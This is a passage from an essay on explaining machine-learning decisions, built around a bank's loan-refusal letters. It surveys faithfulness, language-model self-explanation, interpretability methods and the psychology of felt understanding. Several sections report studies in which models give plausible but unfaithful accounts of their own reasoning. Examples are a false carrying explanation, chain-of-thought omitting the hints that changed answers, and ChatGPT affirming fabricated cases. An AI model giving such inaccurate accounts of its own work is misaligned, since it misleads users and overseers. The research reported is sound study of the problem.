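Comparing results on past applicants would not expose the mistake about renting either, because that copy gave the same result as the network for all of them. The bank would have to invent an applicant who rents and has two loans, and run the network on her.

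### Convincing and faithful

An explanation's *faithfulness* is how well it matches what the model really does. Its *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to people. Rudin gives an example in which plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness. In a photo of a dog, a heat map of the areas that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky highlights the dog. The heat map of the evidence for a transverse flute looks essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first map would probably find it convincing.

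A simple sum also shows that an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The paper found two processes running side by side. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

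That reply is highly plausible because it describes the method schools teach, which gives the right answer to every such sum. But the researchers found that the model used a different method. A faithful explanation, "about 92, ending in 5, so 95", sounds like a lucky guess.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation leads to the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. The explanation about carrying the 1 can have only behavioural faithfulness, and so can the copy that penalises renters. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the next answer. A also needs explanatory faithfulness, because she wants to change one of the steps.

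### What a language model says about itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that people shouldn't expect a language model to report accurately why it gave an answer. When someone asks for a reason, the model runs again and produces a suitable continuation of the conversation, word by word. A real explanation would have to draw on the parameters, training data or internal values behind the answer, and the model's explanation can't reflect these if the model can't consult them. The same is true when the person asks for the answer and the explanation together. Sarkar calls these texts *exoplanations* because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

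People sometimes mistake a model's assurances about its own output for evidence. Some New York lawyers submitted a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were.

The weak point in Sarkar's argument is its "if" clause. As a language model writes, its attention layers carry forward information from earlier words, including internal values it computed while producing its answer. The model may not use these values when it explains the answer, or may never have learned to put them into words. Experiments are needed to find out, because a description of how the model generates text can't settle the question.

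Experiments on models without special training mostly support Sarkar. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent.

Training can improve on this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, worked with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They asked about its internal features. Here a *feature* isn't an input, as it was for the bank, but a pattern of activity inside the network that tends to go with something recognisable in the text, such as the name of a city. The researchers inserted a feature into a model and had the model describe it in words. Another language model then compared each description with an existing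 one and scored the match. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Who described Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, after training | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative, after training | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, after training | 70.3 |
| Nobody: the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 |
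| Llama-3.1-8B, without training | 40.1 |

So a model can learn to describe its own insides, and "cannot" is too strong. Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to themselves, because a model explains itself better than other models explain it, even when those models are more capable. But the predecessor in the table did just as well, so the advantage may come from having similar insides rather than from being the same model. Li and colleagues also found that descriptions were better when the two models were more similar.

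They also trained models to predict what would happen to an answer if one removed part of the question, such as a hint, or changed an internal value. These tasks are closer to what A wants to know, and again models generally did best when predicting themselves. But in every case the researchers first had to obtain the right answers by other methods, so the training can't replace those methods. The training also changes the explaining model, while its explanations are about the original.

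A bank that used an ordinary language model to judge applications shouldn't send A the model's reply to "Why did you refuse her?" as the reason. It could treat the reply as a suggestion to test. If the reply gives the five loans as the reason, the bank can run the application again with four and see whether the decision changes. Sarkar also thinks exoplanations are useful when a person can judge them without knowing how the model works. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, the user needs to know what the formula does, and can try it out.

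#### Is useful reasoning readable?

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and people may want to use this text as the explanation. Siddhant Bhambri, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the text that helps a model most is also the clearest to people. They trained language models on four kinds of reasoning text: the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, summaries of it, explanations of it written afterwards, and program-generated step-by-step solutions that were certain to be correct. They also had 100 people rate how interpretable each kind was. The models trained on the raw reasoning performed best, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable.

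The raw text is more likely to have played a part in the decision, but A will find it hard to follow. The bank could have another model rewrite it more readably for her, but that model could also be wrong.

### Putting a network's insides into words

A network may have millions of internal features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models do it. One model reads passages in which a feature is highly active and writes a short description of the feature. A second model, the *simulator*, uses only this description to predict how active the feature will be at each word of another text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

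Suppose two descriptions compete for one feature:

| | Tokyo | Paris | Chicago | river | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "capital cities" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Predicted from "names of cities" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |

The second description scores higher because it is right about Chicago. Real descriptions score much lower than this. In Li and colleagues' tests, the existing descriptions of Llama's features averaged 0.43, and the trained models' descriptions averaged about 0.45. The 76.2 in the earlier table therefore measures agreement with labels that are only moderately accurate.

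A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not how the feature affects the model's answer. For example, a feature could be active whenever the text names a city and still have no effect on anything the model writes.

#### Checking a description by working backwards

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use existing labels. One language model describes in ordinary prose the network's internal state at a certain point, which is a long list of numbers. A second model sees only this description and tries to rebuild the numbers. The researchers train the two models together and score them on how close the rebuilt numbers come to the originals (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

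One way to check a description of a network's state is to have a second model rebuild the state from it and score the result. A description with no information about the state would score badly, but a false description can score well if the second model can use it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text the network was reading, and that further training doesn't make these rarer. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which some describers started with plausible descriptions and others with implausible ones, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. If training favoured true descriptions, the plausible share should have risen in both groups. It fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent in the first group, and rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent in the second. The result may not hold for larger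 models, but if it does, a good score gives a person little reason to believe a description.

The describer might also ignore the internal state and merely guess at the words around it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with three altered copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three copies read the same text, so a describer that merely reworded the text would have given the same answer each time. The describer gave three different answers, so the method evidently reads something from inside the network, though this doesn't make any particular sentence in its descriptions reliable.

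### Why attribution graphs needed people

A list of features doesn't show how they work together. Lindsey and colleagues designed *attribution graphs*, the method behind the finding about 36 + 59, to show this for one prompt at a time. They first build a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features stand in for some of the original's units, because single units tend to have several unrelated functions and are hard to label. The graph then shows which features were active, how strongly each one raised or lowered others, and how much the replacement failed to reproduce. A program removes the parts of the graph that had little influence.

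What remains can still contain hundreds of features, which people have to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". They looked at the passages in which each feature was active, gave the feature a rough label, and grouped features with related meanings, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

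The grouping takes judgement because the right groups depend on the prompt. Features for other southern states might go together here, but Texas has to stay separate or the simplified graph won't show the crucial step. Annotating one graph fully can take a researcher one or two hours. Lindsey and colleagues call their simplifications subjective, and say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

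Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, for this job. It described each feature in a small Google model and then sorted the descriptions into groups, which cost a few cents for a graph of about 80 features. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. In two of the other three, the features for that step were in the graph but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them, and in the third they weren't in the graph.

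Patel and colleagues tested whether a language model could use a group's description to pick out its member from ten features, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The model succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the groups people had made and 81 per cent with a similar number of groups made automatically. In a second test, on passages of text, both kinds of group scored about 82 per cent. These results can't show that people find the automatic groups easier to understand, because the judge was also a language model.

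The questions about capitals are also easy, because researchers know in advance which step to look for. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers had already found by hand. When Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences without knowing what to expect, another language model picked out the ten most interesting, and people judged two of those worth reporting. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, but its results also come from two questions about capitals.

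### Could people learn what a network has learned?

All this work assumes that people can understand a network's concepts, an assumption Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *explanatory optimism*. They picture the concepts a machine uses and those humans understand as two overlapping circles. People could learn some of the machine's remaining concepts with effort and good teaching. Others might be *alien concepts*, which matter to the machine's behaviour but which no human could understand. The strong form of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important to the machine's behaviour, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it.

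They present this as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, but they do argue that research on networks' internals depends on the weak form. That seems right if the aim is to understand most of what a network does. Someone who wanted to understand only why it refuses loans would need much less.

Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations must leave out more and more as models grow, because people can take in only so much information before an explanation overwhelms them. But how much an explanation leaves out depends on how regular the model is as well as on its size. For example, the bank's formula assigns 606 scores to people with one to six loans, and a single line gives them all without loss. Nobody yet knows how much of a large network is that regular.

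Researchers who extract features from the same network can get a few broad ones or many narrow ones, depending on their settings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that one of these is the true division. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and choose whichever helps them predict and intervene. If Williams and colleagues are right, one can't simply count a network's concepts and ask how many are alien, because the network might look incomprehensible when divided one way and fairly clear when divided another.

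The best evidence for optimism comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts that human games didn't seem to contain, and found positions that illustrated each one. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first.

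The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without definitions, much as Wittgenstein thought people learn to follow a rule. However, the study had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers had also kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. They showed that some machine concepts can be taught to some of the best players in the world, but did not establish how many cannot.

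Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that, if optimism is true, people can come to know whatever machines come to know. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, show why this requires more than explaining the model. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, but even a faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't show that the world works the way the model does. The bank's network might predict defaults very well from the number of loans, and a perfect explanation might confirm this, but low incomes might be causing both the loans and the defaults. A grandmaster can test a new idea by playing it, but to find out what causes defaults, the bank would need evidence from outside the network.

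### Where the chain of explainers can end

A describer model explains the network, a simulator model scores the describer, and a third model may judge them both. Each new checker could need a checker of its own, without end. We can avoid this regress by working out what the original network should do if the explanation is true, then testing whether it does.

Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas example. After choosing their groups and labels, they suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude itself, not in the replacement model, and put in the features for California, which they had found with a question about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". Patel and colleagues similarly changed the middle steps their method had found. Suppressing those steps made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

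The model's features for adding a 6 and a 9 were also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nobody would have predicted this change from the model's own explanation that it carries the 1.

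Such tests can still mislead. Some interventions hold part of the network fixed, so certain effects are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer. Some replacements worked only when the researchers made them unusually strong, which may push the network into states it would never reach on its own. The California test shows that the "Texas" group represents the state, but not that the group is complete or that nothing else contributed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also takes a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two steps.

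How much testing the bank needs depends on what it tells A. "With four loans you would have passed" is about one output, so the bank can check it by running the network once, however complicated the network is. Testing "Each extra loan above three lowers anybody's score" would take many runs, and the bank could never try every applicant. To say that the network treats her five loans as a sign that she is short of money, the bank has to find and alter something inside the network, and even if that test succeeded, other interpretations would be possible. The bank should leave that sentence out of the letter unless it has done the test.

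## Telling felt understanding from understanding

After checking that its letter is true, the bank must also find out whether applicants understand it, and the simplest way is to ask them. Suppose it prints a question at the bottom of each letter, "How well do you understand this decision, from 1 to 7?", and the average answer is 6. A could answer 6 while wrongly believing she would have passed with no loans. The question measures felt understanding, which can be wrong in ways psychologists can partly predict.

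### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood ordinary things, then tested them. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale by studying sample explanations of a crossbow, from shallow to expert. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), they then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them work. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Along the way, they re-rated their original understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that the ratings dropped strongly across several studies and that participants were often shocked at how little they knew.

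Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is more specific than general overconfidence. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the illusion was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and much smaller for facts and for stories, such as the plots of films. So A can probably judge whether she knows the pass mark or how to appeal, but she is worse at judging whether she knows how the model works.

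Ylikoski summarises four reasons Keil suggested for the illusion. People may think they know what they can only read off the object in front of them. They may understand a thing at one level, such as that the brakes stop the car, and assume they also understand the brake lines and pads. They can't easily test themselves, because they don't know what a complete explanation would look like. They also seldom have to explain anything, so they have little experience of failing. The first two reasons could easily apply to A. She can say that three loans would be best when her ICE curve is in front of her, and "your loans lowered your score" may make her feel she knows how they lowered it.

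### What the falling ratings show

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, put numbers on the drop and made it harder to interpret. Their participants rated six items from 1 to 7, explained one of them, and rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The first two experiments used devices, and the third added snow, earthquakes and two economic questions. The table shows how many points the average rating fell:

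| | Experiment 1 (240 people) | Experiment 2 (327 people) | Experiment 3 (264 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item they explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Items they did not explain | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All items, after copying text | not tested | 0.19 | 0.15 |

These falls are small for a seven-point scale. Ratings also fell when people copied out a description of a bedroom, by about half as much as for the explained item in the second experiment and by more than two thirds as much in the third. Some of the fall therefore comes from rating the same thing twice.

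The middle row is more surprising, because failing to explain a zip tells someone nothing about how well she understands snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people generalise from one failure to what they know overall. That may be a healthy reaction, but it means that a lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson also found that ratings fell further for devices people hadn't explained than for those they had. Part of the drop remained a week later, even for devices new to the participants.

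For this reason, asking applicants to explain the decision in their own words before they rate their understanding might not fix the bank's survey. The ratings would probably go down, but they might also go down for applicants who had understood the letter.

Wilson mentions a rival explanation, regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings drift towards the average when people give them a second time. This can't easily explain the whole effect, because low ratings should then rise about as much as high ones fall. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people in all. Rebecca Lawson (2006) found evidence that doesn't depend on second ratings when she tested people on the bicycle. Most of them, including many experts, couldn't correctly draw or identify the position of the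 pedals, chain and frame.

#### Which question did they answer?

Some of the illusion may come from ambiguity, since people who say they understand a device may mean that they can use it. Similarly, somebody who asks "How does this work?" while holding a phone and a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 students by telling some to rate only their knowledge of the physical workings. The illusion disappeared for a hand-operated air pump and shrank for a zip. In Zemla and Corral (2024), *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, 329 students rated their understanding of 41 devices shown in photographs. Those who saw the whole device gave an average rating of 5.37 out of 7, and those who saw its parts exposed gave 4.22. This gap is far larger than any drop in the table, and neither group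 had to explain anything.

The ambiguity can't fully explain the illusion, however. Rozenblit and Keil's crossbow examples had already shown participants what kind of understanding they meant, and the illusion also appeared for tides and earthquakes, which people don't operate. But the bank should still word its question carefully. If it asks A whether she understands "the decision", she may say yes because she understands that the bank has refused her and what she can do about it. A better question is "Do you understand how the number of your loans affected your score?", although she could still be wrong about whether she does.

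### The illusion with an AI system

People who claim to understand a zip can look at one, but applicants see a model only through explanations of single results and have to work out its general behaviour for themselves. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examined whether people without technical training fall for the illusion here. One study had 40 participants and another had 107 online workers, who used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values, the same kind of numbers as A's +5 and −3. People felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

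Xuan and colleagues conclude that simplified explanations of single cases can lead people to overestimate how well they understand the model. This is plausible, and it fits the case of A and C, who could each confidently build a different theory of the bank's model from the same two numbers. But the results of Meyers and colleagues are a reason for some caution, since part of any such decline may come from being asked again.

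### Explanations that satisfy without informing

People can misjudge how much they know, and some explanations make this worse by adding appealing material that tells them nothing.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave participants short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned the brain, which added nothing to the logic. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people are better at judging their own knowledge than other people's, and the neuroscience version added that scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes.

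In the experiments, the added neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to 81 people without training and 22 students on a neuroscience course, especially when the explanation was bad, but not to 48 experts. The follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested 322 people and again found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings. Longer explanations were also more satisfying. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, any reference to the brain had the same effect, even without technical jargon.

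This work didn't use pictures of brains, though journalists and researchers have often cited it as proof that such pictures mislead people. Farah and Hook reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* and found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive. Felt understanding may be easier to change than belief. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which people thought they understood a finding about the brain better from a brain image than from a bar chart of the same information.

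Irrelevant material can also hinder learning. In another experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, students remembered less about how lightning forms if their lecture included interesting asides, such as how many Americans lightning kills each year. A bank that adds facts about its "advanced neural network" to its letter may please applicants but teach them less.

#### Reasons that contain no reason

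A *placebic* reason has the form of an explanation but no content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. For a request of five copies, 60 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 94 per cent when told the researcher was in a rush, and 93 per cent when given the placebic reason "because I have to make copies".

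In a laboratory study, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 users of a meal-recommendation program no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. The placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. A placebic letter from the bank might read, "We refused your application because our system assessed your details and the result was a refusal."

With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two kinds of explanation, and it measured trust, not understanding. In the photocopier experiment, an empty reason worked no better than none when the researcher wanted to make 20 copies. In either case 24 per cent of people agreed, compared with 42 per cent of those given the real reason. People who accept an empty reason for a recipe may therefore object to one for a refused loan.

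Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish users' satisfaction from what they know about a system and how well they perform with it. They warn that giving people more explanation may simply increase their trust. Self-reports can also differ from each other. In a study they cite, reasons for single decisions improved people's immediate satisfaction, while explanations of the whole system affected their final judgement of whether they had understood it.

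#### Fluent explanations from language models

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer. As a remedy, the researchers worded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But participants were judging the answers, and someone can rightly believe an answer without understanding the explanation.

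Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge their own performance by giving 246 participants 20 logic problems to solve with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population who had worked without it, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as information becomes easier to get, because people tend to count what they could look up as something they know. This mechanism has some experimental support. Zemla and Corral cite work in which people claimed to understand a phenomenon better merely because they had heard that scientists understood it. So "our experts can explain every decision" might raise A's rating of the bank's letter even if the letter explained nothing. None of these studies followed people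 over time, so they don't show whether the illusion is growing.

### Is the feeling any guide to the truth?

Trout argued in 2002 that philosophers should stop relying on the sense of understanding. He thought that overconfidence often produces this feeling, which makes it a poor sign that an explanation is correct. Ylikoski points out that Trout cited no studies of explanation, only research on overconfidence in general, some of which critics have since attacked. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments support Trout's conclusion better than his own evidence does, because they found a specific error in how people judge their grasp of explanations. But unlike Trout, Keil doesn't conclude that we should give up the notion of understanding.

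Grimm (2009) accepts that the feeling of understanding is fallible, but thinks it can be reliable if a person's background beliefs are roughly right. A's mistake illustrates this. She assumes that lenders prefer people with fewer debts, and she feels that she understands the −3 because it fits that assumption, but the assumption is false of this model. Her feeling might be reliable with a human lender whose habits she knew. Machine learning can produce rules that nobody would expect, so people's background beliefs are likely to be least reliable where they most need them.

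De Regt agrees with Trout that the feeling of understanding proves nothing, but he views understanding itself more favourably. He holds that scientists need theories that are intelligible to them, and that a theory's intelligibility depends on what they can do with it. Ylikoski also treats understanding as an ability, and considers the sense of understanding an unreliable gauge of it. If they are right, Trout's argument is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but not to stop valuing understanding.

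The experiments only partly settle this dispute. They show that the feeling of understanding can be wrong and that irrelevant material can produce it. They don't show how often it is wrong in ordinary life, since the researchers chose devices with hidden workings and wrote bad explanations on purpose. Some results favour Grimm. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one side by side, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. The feeling also responds to evidence, since people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after they tried and failed to explain a zip.

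Most of the participants were also lay people or students. Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists suffer from the illusion too, partly because they depend on colleagues in other fields whose understanding they can't test, and partly because journals have detailed rules for reporting data but hardly any for explanations. This hypothesis is worth testing on the bank's developers, who each know part of the system.

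### When a reader stops asking

Keil suggested that the sense of understanding works as a signal to stop looking for more information. People need such a signal because they don't have time to learn everything about even a simple device like a can opener. The signal also ends the why-regress in practice, because people stop asking why once they feel they have understood.

Peter Lipton replied to the regress that A can understand her refusal without knowing the reason behind every reason. But she may not have understood it when she stops asking, because she could get the signal to stop from a good letter, a decorated one or an empty one. The regress of interpretations can also stop without understanding. If A reads the bank's note on the −3 and says "Now I see", the series of notes ends, but she may have misread the last one.

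She can understand something even though there is always more to ask. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, asks whether scientists suffer from illusions of understanding in general, given that every explanation of a complex world is incomplete. But an incomplete explanation needn't create an illusion. If A knows that the letter doesn't explain why three is the ideal number of loans, her understanding has a gap, but she isn't deceived about it. She is deceived if she thinks she knows what would happen with no loans and is wrong.

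Heck recommends that scientists expose their illusions with formal models and preregistration, which means recording a prediction or a plan of analysis before seeing the data. A could do something similar by writing down the score she expected with no loans before the bank told her that it was 36. She would then find out that she had misread the letter, however clear it had seemed.

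## Testing understanding with questions and tasks

A can test herself by writing down the score she expects before the bank tells her the real one. The bank can run the same test on a larger scale because it knows what its model does with any application. It can show people a letter, ask them to predict some results, and count how many they get right. The hard part is choosing questions that people can't answer well without understanding the letter.

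### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels.

An *application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation on its intended users as they do their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. The bank could send its letters to real applicants and see how many find errors in their records or succeed when they reapply. This would give the best evidence of whether the letters work, but it is slow and expensive.

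A *human-grounded* evaluation still tests people but gives them a simpler task. The bank might pay volunteers to read a letter and predict who else would pass. The experiments with aliens and their medicines were human-grounded. Such evaluations suit general questions, such as what sort of explanation people can follow in a hurry.

A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a score for something they expect to matter, such as an explanation's length or its faithfulness to the model. The bank's "−3 for loans" would score very well on length. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate after experiments on people have shown that the score is a good substitute, though it can also help with a method that isn't yet ready for users. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work in computer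 science relies on such scores and that studies of users are fairly rare.

### Two ways of predicting a model

Many researchers use "simulatability" more loosely than Zachary Lipton does, to mean how well a person can predict a model's outputs. They test it in two ways. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a case and predicts the model's result. For example, she might be asked whether someone with two loans and 92 per cent of payments on time would pass. The correct answer is yes, with 45 points. In *counterfactual simulation*, she sees a case, its result and an explanation, and then predicts the result for a changed version of the case. For example, she might see that A failed with five loans and be asked what would have happened if A had none.

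Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking people what would have to change to produce a different result. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made the changes themselves and asked people to predict what the model would do, a method that is easier to use with many questions.

In both tests, the right answer is what the model does, even if the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a system that identifies birds, scored participants separately on naming the bird and on predicting the model's answer. A participant could name the bird correctly but fail to predict that the model would get it wrong. If a model is nearly always right, a birdwatcher can predict its answers well by naming the bird and ignoring the explanation. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases of which their models got about half wrong.

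A person may also predict wrongly because the explanation is wrong. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) points out that a person's prediction can match either the AI model or the simpler model that explains it. For example, someone who correctly reads the decision tree that approximates the bank's formula will predict that B fails, although the formula passes him. If the bank compares her answers with both the tree and the formula, it can see that she understood the explanation and that the explanation was wrong.

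### When an explanation gives the answer away

Suppose the bank tests its feature importance explanations by asking volunteers to predict results for new applicants, and shows each applicant's explanation beside the question. One explanation is "Average score 39. Payments +5, loans −3." A volunteer can add these numbers to get 41, see that this is below 44, and correctly predict a refusal. She could get every question right this way without learning how the model treats loans. If the bank then asked her about someone with six loans and showed no explanation, she would have to guess.

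In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) imagine an explanation that is merely a code for the model's answer. People could predict the answer perfectly from it without learning anything about how the model works. Hase and Bansal note that LIME's explanations also reveal the model's answer, because they display a predicted probability.

Researchers can avoid the problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others. Whether to hide the explanations during the test depends on the claim. If the bank claims only that people can use a chart while looking at it, they can keep the chart during the test, provided it doesn't contain the answer. The bank should take the chart away if it claims that people have learned how its model works. Removing the chart also tests memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember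 what they had learned. Colin and colleagues reduced this burden by letting people refer to material during the test.

### A test of the bank's letter

The bank could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what readers should be able to do. For A's letter, this might be to say which numbers of loans would pass with a given payment record.
2. Assign people to groups at random, and give one group the result without an explanation. Another group could get something that looks like an explanation but contains no information, in case any extra material makes people concentrate harder.
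3. Ask about applicants whom nobody has seen yet, with equal numbers of passes and failures.
4. Remove the explanation before the test if the bank claims that people will remember what they learned.
5. Include some questions that the explanation can't answer, and offer "cannot tell" as an option for every question.

Whether a test detects a misunderstanding depends on which applicants it covers. Suppose a reader wrongly believes that anyone with A's payment record passes with four loans or fewer. If the bank asks her about people with two, four, six and seven loans, she gets all four right. If it asks about people with none, one, two and four, she gets only two right, because she wrongly expects those with no loans or one loan to pass. Both tests have two passes and two failures, but only the second can detect her mistake. The bank should find out which misreadings are common and choose cases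 where they lead to wrong answers.

#### Scoring "cannot tell"

Suppose a test has ten questions, and the explanation can answer four of them. The correct response to the other six is "cannot tell". The table shows how three readers would do:

| Reader | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the chart perfectly but never says "cannot tell" | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 40% |
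| Says "cannot tell" every time | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 60% |
| Reads the chart fairly well and notices some of its limits | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 60% |

Someone who never looked at the chart gets a higher total score than someone who read it perfectly, and ties with the reader who has the best all-round understanding. The totals also depend on the mix of questions. With six answerable and four unanswerable questions, the first two readers would swap scores.

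The bank should therefore report two rates for each reader: 100 and 0 per cent for the first, 0 and 100 for the second, and 75 and 50 for the third. Xuan and colleagues used this mix of questions to test the Explanation Navigator and reported both rates.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) takes another approach to testing the explanations that language models give of their own answers. People judge whether an explanation implies an answer to a new question, and the researchers set the question aside if it doesn't. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's. This doesn't penalise an explanation for cases it makes no claim about, but an explanation that implies an answer to only one question has a precision of 100 per cent if that answer matches the model's. Hase and Bansal made people answer every question so that very narrow explanations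 would gain no advantage, although some answers must have been guesses. Reporting precision along with the number of questions the explanation implies an answer to would avoid both problems.

#### How many people to test

Suppose 60 per cent of people without an explanation predict a new result correctly, and the bank hopes its letter will raise this to 72 per cent. Each person answers one question. If the letter has no effect, the bank wants at most a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference anyway. If the letter does produce the 12-point rise, the bank wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, which statisticians call 80 per cent *power*. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

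n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.66 × 0.34) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.28)]² ÷ (0.72 − 0.60)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The 0.66 is the average of the two success rates, and 0.34 is the average failure rate. The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance. The square brackets come to 1.31 + 0.56 = 1.87, and the square of that is about 3.50. Dividing by 0.0144 gives about 243 people per group, or 486 in all.

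Detecting smaller effects requires many more people. If the letter raised correct predictions to only 66 per cent, the bank would need about 1,015 people per group.

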